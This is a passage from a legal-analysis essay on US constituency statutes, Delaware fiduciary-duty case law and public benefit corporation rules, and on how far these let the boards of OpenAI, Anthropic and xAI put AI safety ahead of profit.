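# Constituency statutes and public benefit corporation law as a legal basis for AI company governance

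## Directors' duties and the constituency statutes of the takeover era

A constituency statute is a US state law that permits, or in rare cases requires, a company's directors to consider stakeholders other than shareholders, such as employees, customers, suppliers, creditors, the towns where the company has plants, and the public. Most states have such a statute, and many date from the 1980s, when legislators wanted to slow the hostile takeovers that were breaking up old industrial companies. The public benefit corporation is a later and stronger legal form. It is a for-profit company whose charter (its founding document) names a public benefit that directors must balance against the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have both adopted this form.

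These AI companies raise money from investors but say they put safety first. A director who takes that claim seriously needs to know whether acting on it is legal. That depends on what directors may do, what they must do, and who can enforce their duties.

### Whom directors serve

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board runs the business or appoints the executives who run it. Because directors control other people's money, courts hold them to fiduciary duties: a duty of care, to inform themselves and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, to act for the company's good rather than their own. The idea is about two centuries old in America. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery describes an 1832 New York case in which directors obtained a charter to mine coal, then used the shareholders' capital to speculate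 in stocks for themselves. The judge ruled that directors who misapply a company's funds must repay the loss.

In Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, directors owe their duties to "the corporation and its stockholders" (Delaware's term for shareholders). The view that directors must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interest is called shareholder primacy. Lawyers have argued over it since at least the 1930s, when Adolf Berle defended it against Merrick Dodd, who thought directors should also consider employees, suppliers, creditors and the general public. *Lessons Learned from the Capitulation of the Constituency Statute* (Standley, 2012) begins its history of the statutes with that debate.

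The dispute hardly matters for most of a company's life because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company, in the words of the Delaware Supreme Court's *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co* (1985). Under this presumption, a court will not overturn a decision that has any rational business purpose. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves, or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder.

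Courts therefore do not fully enforce the duties that directors owe. A board that raises wages purely out of kindness may have breached its duty to shareholders, but if it can say that contented workers are more productive, no judge will inquire much further. Directors can offer a similar justification for nearly anything a company does for its stakeholders, and it is often true.

In a hostile takeover, the bidder bypasses the board and makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders, usually above the market price. *The Economics and Constitutionality of Pennsylvania's Third Generation of Anti-Takeover Legislation* (Gaffney, 1990) describes how tender offers displaced the older proxy contest, a campaign for shareholders' votes, during the 1960s, partly because securities law did not yet regulate them. Congress responded with the Williams Act of 1968, which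 required bidders to disclose who they were, where their money came from and what they planned to do with the company, but did not regulate the substance of the bid.

By the 1980s, many bidders were paying with money borrowed by selling high-risk "junk" bonds, and the acquired company then had to service the debt. Tyler (1994), in *Other Constituency Statutes*, reports that after these takeovers employees lost their jobs, older plants closed, suppliers lost customers, and existing bondholders saw the value of their bonds fall. Federal law gave shareholders some protection but gave these other groups none. But Tyler also cites the law professor Jonathan Macey, who argued that takeovers do not harm stakeholders and that stakeholders can protect themselves by contract.

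A cash takeover bid puts the target company's board in an awkward position. The bid offers shareholders an immediate premium, and those who sell have no further stake in the company, so they lose the long-term interest that normally aligns them with everyone else. The directors must advise on the bid, but they stand to lose their seats if it succeeds.

### Four Delaware cases

Mesa Petroleum owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal when it bid for another 37% in April 1985, at $54 a share in cash. Shareholders who held out would get securities with a nominal value of $54, which Unocal called junk bonds, so even those who thought $54 too low were under pressure to sell. Unocal's board met for nine and a half hours, heard from its bankers that the shares were worth more than $60, and rejected the bid. It then offered to buy the remaining 49% of the stock for debt with a face value of $72 a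 share if Mesa got its majority, but excluded Mesa from the offer.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the plan, but it applied a new, stricter test, now called enhanced scrutiny. The court was concerned about the "omnipresent specter" that directors fighting a takeover may be protecting themselves, so it required them to pass this test before they get the benefit of the business judgment rule. They must show that they had reasonable grounds, after a proper investigation, to see a danger to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger. The court added that a board weighing the danger may consider the bid's effect on "creditors, customers, employees, and perhaps even the community generally".

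That aside, in parentheses in the original, gave boards a basis in Delaware takeover law for considering stakeholders, though how broad a basis is open to dispute. In *McRitchie*, the Court of Chancery reads it narrowly. On its reading, a threat to the company can come through any stakeholder group, as when a rival tries to poach the workforce, and the board may respond to the threat to that group, but it does so for the shareholders' benefit. That seems to be an accurate reading of the law that followed, though the passage itself contains no such limit.

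The limit came within a year, in a fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 1985, Pantry Pride, controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman, made a hostile bid for Revlon at $47.50 a share. Revlon's board responded by exchanging 10 million of the company's shares for notes, a form of company debt, with covenants that restricted further borrowing and so hindered a hostile buyer. Pantry Pride kept raising its price, and the board turned to a friendlier buyer, the investment firm Forstmann Little. But Forstmann's deal required the board to waive the covenants. The notes fell from around 100 to 87.50, and angry noteholders threatened to sue.

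In October Forstmann offered $57.25 a share, a dollar more than Pantry Pride's latest bid, and promised to support the value of the notes. In exchange it wanted, among other things, an option to buy two Revlon divisions if another bidder acquired 40% of Revlon's shares. The option price was at least $100 million less than Revlon's banker thought the divisions were worth. The board agreed, which effectively ended the auction.

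In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duties. Once the break-up of the company became inevitable, their role changed from defending it to acting as "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". The company's noteholders were entitled only to what their contract gave them. The court wrote that a board may have regard for other constituencies only where there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". A company that will continue to exist can treat its creditors generously in the hope of borrowing cheaply later, but that justification is unavailable when the company is being sold, so its directors have no lawful reason to accept less for the shareholders to spare someone else.

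*Revlon* left open how a court would treat directors who were not selling the company and did not want to maximise profit. A dispute at Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, tested that question. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, kept most of the site free and regarded it as a public service. eBay had bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, changed the board elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat, issued themselves new shares that cut eBay's holding to 24.9%, and adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would dilute anyone who bought too much stock. They said the pill would protect the site's culture after their deaths.

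In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware trial judge found the craigslist directors' wish to serve communities admirable but struck down their poison pill. Because they had formed a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, the directors had to promote the corporation's value for the benefit of its shareholders. The judge wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." The judge also struck down the share issue but upheld the change to board elections, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's case summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

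The line about "Inc." does not quite settle the matter, though people often quote it as if it did. The judge also found as a fact that the directors had adopted the pill to punish eBay, and he was applying enhanced scrutiny, which required them to justify their actions. In the same passage he wrote that under the business judgment rule a court will not question a rational view that higher pay, a charitable gift or a particular culture ultimately promotes shareholder value. Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to argue that their company's culture did. A board in their position would probably have won if it could honestly have made that argument about an ordinary business decision. The judge also remarked that if the two men had been the only shareholders affected, there would have been no one to object.

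In *McRitchie*, James McRitchie, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, claimed that the company's directors focused too much on Meta's own value. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that hold a slice of the whole market, so they lose on their other holdings if Meta makes money in ways that damage the rest of the economy. McRitchie pointed to internal research which found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and to the $44 billion Meta spent on buying back shares in 2021, compared with $5 billion on safety. He argued that directors who owe duties to diversified shareholders must take harm to the wider economy into account.

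Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on others and so doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Pollution is the standard example. The Court of Chancery accepted McRitchie's facts as true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, but still dismissed his. Delaware follows a "single-firm model", in which directors serve shareholders only as investors in that company. The judge found the same assumption behind *Unocal*, *Revlon* and a 2007 ruling that directors owe no fiduciary duties to creditors even when the company is close to insolvency. He noted that companies can adopt a different model in their charters.

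The danger an AI model poses to the public is an externality too. After *McRitchie*, a shareholder of an ordinary Delaware company cannot force its board to reduce that danger by arguing that the model would harm shareholders' other investments.

The opinion is less clear than it might be about what the board may choose to do. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a comment on the decision in the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the outcome unsurprising but criticises the court's broad phrasing for casting doubt on a board's freedom to act voluntarily. The worry has some basis, since Laster writes that loyalty requires directors to seek to maximise the firm's value for its shareholders. Yet one of his footnotes shows how much the business judgment rule still allows. He discusses a company that bought out its retirees at $162.46 a share shortly before a sale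 worth about $700 a share. The board was within its rights to do so, but he says it could also have let the retirees keep their stock, provided the directors believed that current staff would see the generosity and work harder as a result.

### State legislatures against the raiders

While Delaware's judges were defining directors' duties case by case, legislators in other states wanted to keep local companies out of the hands of raiders. Their first laws regulated tender offers through disclosure rules, hearings and waiting periods. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law of this type as a burden on interstate commerce. The law covered companies with enough shareholders or business in Illinois, even if they were chartered elsewhere, as a casebook note in H2O's *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* explains.

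Gaffney recounts that after *MITE*, states redrafted their takeover laws to look like ordinary corporate law. States have always set the rules for the companies they charter, including the duties of directors. Pennsylvania passed the first constituency statute in 1983, the year after *MITE*.

Pennsylvania acted three years before the *Revlon* opinion and two years before *Unocal*, so its statute was not a reply to either. A common account nonetheless treats the constituency statutes as a response to *Revlon*. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), an annual report from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, says that Delaware took a narrow view of directors' duties and other states responded by clarifying or rejecting it. Some of the later statutes may well have had that purpose, but Pennsylvania's legislators were responding to takeovers. Standley describes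 the statutes as parts of anti-takeover packages that legislatures rushed through while company boards lobbied for them, and quotes Macey's remark that managers were getting from politicians the job security they could not get from the market.

The Supreme Court gave state takeover laws legal support in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), when it upheld an Indiana statute that applied only to companies chartered in that state. When a buyer's holding crossed 20%, a third or a half of the votes, the newly acquired shares carried no vote unless the disinterested shareholders agreed. Dynamics was trying to raise its stake in CTS from 9.6% to 27.5%. The Indiana statute left the decision to shareholders, but many of the laws that followed strengthened boards instead.

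Weller (1989), in *Pennsylvania Says, Not in My House*, lists about a dozen states with recent takeover laws and attributes most of these laws to *CTS*. The laws were of several kinds, and not all were constituency statutes. Pennsylvania's act of March 1988, for example, expressly authorised poison pills and required a buyer to offer the remaining shareholders fair value once its holding reached 20%, down from 30%.

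Two years later Pennsylvania went further than any other state. Under its 1990 package, raiders had to give up short-term profits from failed bids, lost some of their voting rights, and had to honour existing labour contracts if they won. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pennsylvania Gets Nation's Strictest Anti-Takeover Law*, the law's drafters first meant it to protect a single company, the floor-covering manufacturer Armstrong World Industries. The governor signed it a few blocks from Armstrong's headquarters, three days before a shareholder meeting where the Belzberg family of Canada planned to fight for board seats. Opponents filed two lawsuits against the law within hours.

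### What the statutes provide

The typical constituency statute is permissive and covers every kind of decision. Illinois directors, for example, may consider "the effects of any action" on employees, suppliers, customers and communities, along with "all other pertinent factors". Standley classifies Illinois separately, arguing that its directors owe their primary duty to the corporation rather than to shareholders, but the statute's wording is so close to that of other states that the distinction is hard to maintain.

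A smaller group of permissive statutes, including Pennsylvania's and Indiana's, adds that the board need not treat any one group's interest as dominant. Millon's *Redefining Corporate Law* opens with Indiana's text, which lists shareholders alongside employees, suppliers, customers and communities, and ends with "any other factors the director considers pertinent". Pennsylvania directors may likewise weigh the effects on all groups, and may conclude that the company's interests lie in its "continued independence", which means turning a bidder away. Under a plain permissive statute, a judge can hold that directors may consider workers so long as shareholders come first, which is roughly the position in *Revlon*. That reading is much harder to defend where the statute says no interest has to dominate. Pennsylvania's version came before a court in the 1990s contest for the railroad Conrail.

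Other statutes apply only when someone is trying to buy the company, so they don't help a board that wants to hold back a profitable product because it might hurt people. Oregon's statute begins "When evaluating any offer of another party" and lets directors "give due consideration to the social, legal and economic effects" on employees, customers, suppliers and communities. A 2009 bill to extend it to all corporate decisions died in committee.

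Only Connecticut clearly made consideration a duty. From 1988, its directors "shall consider" the interests of employees, customers, creditors and suppliers, along with community and societal considerations. Some scholars also call Arizona's statute mandatory, but its wording is ambiguous. Connecticut's rule did not require directors to act on behalf of these groups or give the groups a right to sue, and no court ever examined it in substance. In 2010 the legislature replaced "shall" with "may", perhaps to weaken the rule or perhaps, as Standley allows, because it had never meant "shall" to be binding.

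Published counts of the states with constituency statutes range from 28 to 41. Charles Hansen's 1991 survey listed 28. Standley gives 29 for 1999 and 41 for 2012, while a Grunin Center report published in 2025 gives 32. Legislatures passed some statutes after 1991, which explains part of the difference, but the lower figure in the 2025 report does not mean that nine states repealed theirs after 2012. The Grunin Center took its figure from older notes by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, and Standley's 41 also relies on earlier articles.

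The rest of the difference probably comes from differing definitions. Standley counts thirteen states, including Oregon, whose statutes deal specifically with takeovers, and leaving them out lowers the total by almost a third. It is safe to say that most states have a constituency statute, but a more precise number is of little use without an explanation of which statutes it includes.

Delaware passed an anti-takeover law in the late 1980s but has never had a constituency statute. Directors of Delaware companies work under *Unocal*, *Revlon* and later cases. Directors' duties depend on the state that chartered the company, regardless of where its offices or staff are. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so neither can rely on a constituency statute. Any legal room their boards have to put safety ahead of profit must come from the business judgment rule, their own charters, or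 Delaware's public benefit corporation law.

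## Objections to constituency statutes and evidence of what they changed

In 1990, as constituency statutes spread, the American Bar Association's Committee on Corporate Laws considered adding one to its model corporation act, which many states copy, but decided against it. Standley reports that a large majority of members thought legislatures were altering the relationship between directors and shareholders, "perhaps unwittingly", to fight takeovers. They wanted a national debate before a change of that size. In its report, *Other Constituencies Statutes: Potential for Confusion*, the committee advised courts to treat the statutes as restating existing law unless a legislature had clearly intended something else. Under that reading, directors could favour workers or towns only where shareholders would also gain, roughly as in *Revlon*.

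That advice would have left the statutes with almost no effect. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita 2021) rejects it, even though the paper argues that the statutes failed. Iowa allows directors to conclude that harm to a stakeholder group outweighs the financial benefit to shareholders, and Tennessee shields directors from liability if they turn down a bid because it would hurt employees or local communities. Business leaders and unions also lobbied hard for these laws, which would be odd if the laws changed nothing. The paper found only two articles and two student notes in the literature that support the narrow reading.

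Courts have said little about constituency statutes. Standley thinks judges have mostly interpreted them to bring them closer to Delaware law, but courts sided with the boards in most of the cases he describes. In *Baron v. Strawbridge* (1986), for instance, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that a company fighting a tender offer could properly consider the effects on its employees, customers and community. Federal courts in Wisconsin and Maine ruled similarly. The committee was right about the confusion, though. Of the 17 states that Bebchuk and colleagues studied, courts in six had expressly rejected *Revlon*, courts in three had followed it, and the other eight had no ruling.

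### Arguments for and against

A more basic objection is that a board with several goals is accountable to no one. Shareholders can judge a board with one goal by how well it meets that goal. A board with several can justify a poor share price by pointing to the jobs it saved, and justify layoffs by pointing to the share price. A standard treatise by James Cox and Thomas Hazen warns of "the unbridled discretion of management" to choose whom to favour.

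The objection has limited force in everyday business, because the business judgment rule already lets directors justify almost any decision. It is more serious in a takeover. The threat of a hostile bid is one of the few things that disciplines bad managers, and a constituency statute gives directors a respectable reason to refuse a bid. Directors who say they are protecting the workforce may be protecting their own jobs, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

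Some critics have also predicted gridlock. Timothy Fort, whom Standley cites, thought companies could weigh the interests of employees and other insiders but might struggle to make decisions if they had to do the same for suppliers and community groups. This objection seems weak against laws that only permit directors to consider such groups, since a busy board can choose not to.

Stakeholders can do nothing if the board ignores them, because no constituency statute gives them standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The statutes of Georgia, Nevada and New York expressly rule it out. A defender could reply that lawsuits by rival groups would leave judges to run the company, and that the statutes were meant to protect directors whom shareholders might sue. But that protection is useful only to directors who already want to help stakeholders.

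Constituency statutes let directors consider stakeholders other than shareholders, but Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that few directors use this discretion to benefit those stakeholders. Shareholders elect directors, much of a director's wealth is often in the company's stock, and the market for executives rewards a rising share price. Directors have no comparable incentive to serve employees or the public. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expect directors to help stakeholders only as far as this also serves shareholders. The two also think wider discretion could do harm, by insulating managers from shareholders and by persuading the public that it needs less regulation.

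Defenders of the statutes have a reasonable answer to the objection about self-interested boards. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued in 1992 that if the statutes mean anything, they "must permit directors to make some trade-offs between their various constituencies". A court can accept this and still police directors' motives. It could leave ordinary decisions about wages or products to the business judgment rule, and in a takeover apply something like the *Unocal* test, counting harm to workers or towns as a danger in its own right. Directors who first showed concern for the workforce when the bid arrived would struggle to pass that test.

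Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout offered a deeper defence in 1999 with their "team production" theory of the corporation. Many people besides shareholders make investments in a company that are worth little anywhere else. For example, an engineer spends ten years learning one firm's machines, or a supplier builds a factory next door. Whoever controls the company can then force worse terms on them, and no contract can foresee every way of doing it. If they expect this, they will not invest. On this account, everyone who invests, including shareholders, benefits from handing control to a board that none of them commands. The board mediates among them, dividing the gains so that everyone stays willing to contribute. Its independence from shareholders therefore benefits them too, so a statute that protects this independence makes sense.

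The theory explains why people might want a neutral board better than why they would get one, since only shareholders vote for directors. Blair and Stout replied that the scattered shareholders of a large public company have little real control over its board, but this was more plausible in 1999, when activist funds were less common and executives held less stock. The theory also fits the public poorly, because someone harmed by a company's product may have made no investment in the company.

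### The fight for Conrail

Pennsylvania's statute, one of the strongest, had its best-known test when two railroads competed to buy a third, Conrail. In October 1996 Conrail's board agreed to merge with CSX for a mix of cash and CSX shares. Norfolk Southern then offered more, all in cash. Conrail's board stayed with CSX, and Norfolk Southern sued.

The federal district court ruled for the directors in January 1997. According to Standley, it relied on the constituency statute and held that directors need not treat shareholders' financial welfare as their paramount concern. A Delaware board that had put its company up for sale would have had to take the better price. Nickerson (1998) notes that the district court and the federal appeals court both upheld Conrail's defences on motions for preliminary injunctions, so the judges were deciding whether to stop the board before a trial and never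 gave a final judgment after one.

Conrail's shareholders effectively defeated its merger with CSX, as Nickerson explains. Pennsylvania law required a buyer that reached a 20% stake to offer the remaining shareholders fair value in cash. This would have made the deal unworkable, because it relied on paying many of them in CSX stock, so Conrail asked its shareholders to opt out of the rule. They refused, and CSX and Norfolk Southern later agreed to buy Conrail together and divide it between them.

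Pennsylvania had written the 20% rule to hinder corporate raiders, but in this case it blocked the merger the board wanted. The constituency statute protected the directors from successful lawsuits over preferring the lower offer, but it could not make shareholders accept it. A board that wants to put something ahead of the share price needs either shareholders who agree or a structure that limits their voting power.

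### What boards obtained for stakeholders

Conrail is one case, but Bebchuk and colleagues studied what directors usually do with their discretion. They examined every buyout they could find from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm acquired a public company covered by a constituency statute. They left out deals worth less than $50 million, deals in states where companies could opt in or out of the statute, and deals in which the buyer already held 20% or more of the company. For each of the remaining 110 deals, they read the merger agreement and the proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before a vote).

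They chose private equity deals because these buyers usually borrow heavily and have strong reasons to cut costs. One large study they cite found that employment at public companies fell by 13%, relative to similar firms, in the two years after a private equity buyout. A board that cared about its workforce would have had reason to ask for protections for employees.

The boards had time to ask, and some bargaining power. The median deal took about 172 days from first contact to signature, and in 78% of deals the price or terms improved along the way. Shareholders received a median premium of 25% over the earlier share price. Top executives as a group received a median of $13 million for their shares and another $8 million in severance, cashed-out stock awards and similar payments. Stakeholders got much less:

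| Protection in the deal | Share of the 110 deals |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits maintained for a time for staff the buyer kept | 68% |
| Pledge to keep the headquarters where it was | 8% |
| Pledge to continue local investment or philanthropy | 4% |
| Any limit on layoffs | 3% |
| Any protection for customers | 1% |
| Any protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | 0% |

According to the article's text, five deals had some provision on layoffs, which would be nearer 5%. The pay guarantees typically lasted a year and did not stop the buyer from dismissing anyone. The only protection for customers was a promise to respect an existing privacy policy. Ninety-four percent of the agreements barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise made for their benefit. When investors bought Heinz, the proxy statement designated Pittsburgh the "global home" of the brand. Two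 months after the deal closed, the company announced 600 job cuts in the US and Canada, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

Bebchuk and his co-authors also tested several other explanations for why boards obtained so little for stakeholders. One was that directors feared a judge would apply *Revlon* anyway, but the 58 deals in states that had rejected *Revlon* were much like the others. Another was that shareholders would have voted down a deal that gave something to workers. Yet in 30 deals the premium was above 25% and holders of more than 70% of all shares voted in favour, which left room for a small concession. Only two of these 30 deals contained anything for stakeholders: a one-year pledge about a headquarters, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a promise to keep 25 named employees. The 16 deals from 2017 to 2019 were no better for stakeholders, although executives were by then talking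 about them a good deal. Bebchuk and his co-authors conclude that incentives are the most likely explanation.

The evidence is strong on what it covers, but the sample contains only companies with a statute, so it cannot measure how they differed from companies without one. It also contains only completed sales, so it leaves out any case in which a board used its statute to refuse a buyer who planned mass layoffs. Legislators had wanted the statutes mainly to let boards refuse bids. The study doesn't cover ordinary business decisions either. It does show that directors who were already negotiating a sale hardly ever used their power to protect stakeholders.

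### Patents and the trouble with natural experiments

Economists have looked for wider effects by treating the statutes as a natural experiment. States adopted them at different times, so a researcher can compare how companies changed after their state adopted one with how companies elsewhere changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the statutes.

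Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) found that companies produced more patents, and more heavily cited ones, after their states adopted constituency statutes. MIT News' *A stake in innovation* reports increases of at least 6.4% in patents and 6.3% in citations per patent, based on about 160,000 observations of companies in 34 states with statutes and 16 without. Kacperczyk's explanation is that employees who feel secure take more risks, and that managers under less pressure over quarterly profits can fund research that takes years to produce results.

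Other studies with similar designs report mixed effects. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* finds that sales growth rose by 1.7% in companies whose states adopted a statute. Bouslah, Liñares-Zegarra and Marhfor (2025), in *Stakeholder Orientation and Investment Efficiency*, use data from 1975 to 2019 and find that companies invested less efficiently after adoption. Efficiency fell mainly in spending on knowledge and other intangibles, and did not change significantly for tangible assets. Companies may have spent more on research, obtained more patents and wasted some of the money. Some of these results may also reflect the method rather than the statutes.

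*Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) gives several reasons to doubt studies that treat state takeover laws as natural experiments. Until *MITE* in 1982, 38 states had older takeover laws that protected managers very strongly, so a study that treats the 1970s as an unprotected "before" period has its comparison partly backwards. States then passed at least 153 newer takeover laws of five main types, often several in one bill, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one from the rest. Many companies already had defences of their own, and court rulings changed how much protection a given law provided. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that covered them, as Armstrong did in Pennsylvania, so their coverage was not a matter of chance.

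Accounting for these problems changed the results when Karpoff and Wittry re-ran earlier work on business combination laws, which delay a raider's merger with its target or the sale of the target's assets. They examined seven outcomes, including profitability, debt and cash holdings. For four of the seven, the laws' apparent effect became statistically insignificant when they controlled for the legal background. They also repeated a study by Julian Atanassov that had linked the laws to fewer patents. That link disappeared except among companies that had lobbied for the laws, and they instead found a negative link between patents and laws authorising poison pills.

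None of this directly refutes Flammer and Kacperczyk, who studied a different type of law. But their finding fits poorly with the others, because researchers have now credited one part of the states' takeover packages with raising innovation and another with lowering it. MIT News reports that Flammer and Kacperczyk answer the worry about lobbying by saying that states adopted the statutes to fend off takeovers rather than to please innovative firms. The same motive produced the rest of the package, however, so the effects of the statutes may be hard to separate from those of the other laws. The dates are also uncertain. MIT News names Ohio, in 1984, as the first state to adopt a statute, though Pennsylvania acted in 1983. If the study also used 1984 as the starting date, it counted some Pennsylvania companies as uncovered when the statute already applied to them.

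In *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, Baker (2025) applies newer statistical methods, designed for laws that take effect at different times in different places, and finds scant evidence that state takeover laws consistently affected companies. He attributes this to the "shadow pill", a board's ability to adopt a poison pill whenever a bidder appears. This gives the board strong protection even if it has never adopted a pill, so further laws add little. Most of the research he reviews concerns other kinds of takeover law, so his findings do not settle whether constituency statutes had an effect. Still, the reported gain in patents is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Even if it is real, a company that files more patents is not necessarily more careful with the public.

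### Nevada, Texas and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's counterpart to the public benefit corporation. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it chose a state with a constituency statute.

Nevada's constituency statute, in force since 1991, is among the broadest. Directors may "consider or assign weight to the interests of any particular person or group", and the listed interests include employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and society. The main court ruling on it, in 1997, went against ITT's board, which had tried to put off its annual meeting during a hostile bid from Hilton. Standley thinks the ruling weakened the statute, because the court held that other groups' interests could not outweigh shareholders' rights. Bebchuk and colleagues read the decision more narrowly, as protecting the right to vote at an annual meeting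 and leaving open how directors weigh money against other interests. The narrower reading fits the statute's wording better, so a Nevada board can give safety great weight, but it can't stop shareholders from replacing it for doing so.

xAI was briefly a benefit corporation, and during that time its directors had to consider stakeholders. Nevada filings show that it had given up the status by May 2024 and become an ordinary Nevada corporation. Its directors could still consider stakeholders under the constituency statute, but they no longer had to. Some lawyers missed the change. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a post by the law firm Farrell Fritz about a later funding round that valued xAI at $50 billion, still presents the company as a benefit corporation and asks whether investors have overlooked the risks.

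SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026. SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' duties. Nevada's statute may still apply to xAI's own board, but that board now has only one shareholder to satisfy, SpaceX, which makes the important decisions.

Texas adopted its provision in 2006. Bebchuk and his co-authors list the groups each statute names, and for Texas they list only society and the environment, not employees, customers or suppliers. The Texas statute is the only one of the 17 in their study that names the environment. This short list may be enough for AI safety, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are members of the public with no connection to the company.

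Suppose SpaceX's directors wanted to hold back a profitable model because tests suggested it could help someone build a weapon. In Texas, they could cite the danger to society. They could probably do the same in Delaware by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. The Texas provision would matter most if the directors admitted that the delay would cost shareholders money they would never get back. Even then, their position would be less secure than in Nevada or Pennsylvania, since Texas is not among the states that Bebchuk and his co-authors list as expressly denying priority to any group.

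If the same directors decided to release the model, the statute would not stop them. It does not require them to discuss the danger, let alone act on it, and a member of the public who feared the model could not sue them under the statute. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes and can replace directors who disagree with him, so in practice the law leaves the choice largely to him.

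## OpenAI and the duty to balance in public benefit corporation law

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) requires directors to consider interests other than the shareholders', whereas a constituency statute only permits them to. Under section 362 of the state's corporation law, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the named benefit. This duty covers ordinary business decisions as well as takeovers.

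The statute doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, and section 365(b) makes it hard to challenge the balance directors choose. Directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as in effect a business judgment rule written into statute. PBC directors therefore have a wider duty than ordinary directors, but courts review their decisions about as leniently.

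Section 365(c) weakens the duty further. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on personal liability. Many Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a director who overlooks the public benefit will seldom owe damages.

### The MPower ruling

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) was the first written decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery explained how these rules apply to a change of control. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was short of money. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million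 in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. A funding round in 2021 had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would raise the lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%.

A committee of three directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for a better offer and approved the deal in March 2025. Shareholders with more than half the stock had written to object to the deal and ask for a vote, but the company never held one. A group with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee, arguing that it should have searched harder for a deal that diluted them less.

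Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case on 29 July 2026. He held that the *Revlon* duty to get shareholders the best price is incompatible with a duty to balance, so it does not bind the directors of a PBC. The shareholders then lost under section 365(b), largely because they had conceded that the committee members were independent and disinterested, and had admitted having no facts that showed gross negligence. Their complaint concerned only money, one of the three interests. They argued in a later brief that the committee had never balanced anything, but it was too late to add the claim, and they had no evidence for it because they had not asked to inspect the company's records. Cook treated the "sound judgment" condition as the old test for corporate waste. Under that test, shareholders must show that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave, and MPower had received the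 cash it needed.

He left two questions open. One is whether courts should still apply some form of enhanced scrutiny when control of a PBC changes, asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance. The other is whether "informed" in section 365(b) means reasonably informed or merely not grossly negligent. He also declined to apply section 365(c) because the defendants had not raised it. This is a trial court's ruling on a thin complaint, and better-prepared plaintiffs might get further.

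Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that has represented OpenAI, summarises the ruling as holding that PBC directors "can and must" balance. Their power to balance is now fairly secure. If an AI company organised as a PBC were for sale, its board could choose a careful buyer over a reckless one who offered more, which *Revlon* would forbid in an ordinary company. The duty to balance is much less secure, because the MPower committee won without having to show that it had considered the students at all.

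### OpenAI's mission-first years

OpenAI began with a stricter duty than balancing. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, and the state attorney general represents its beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

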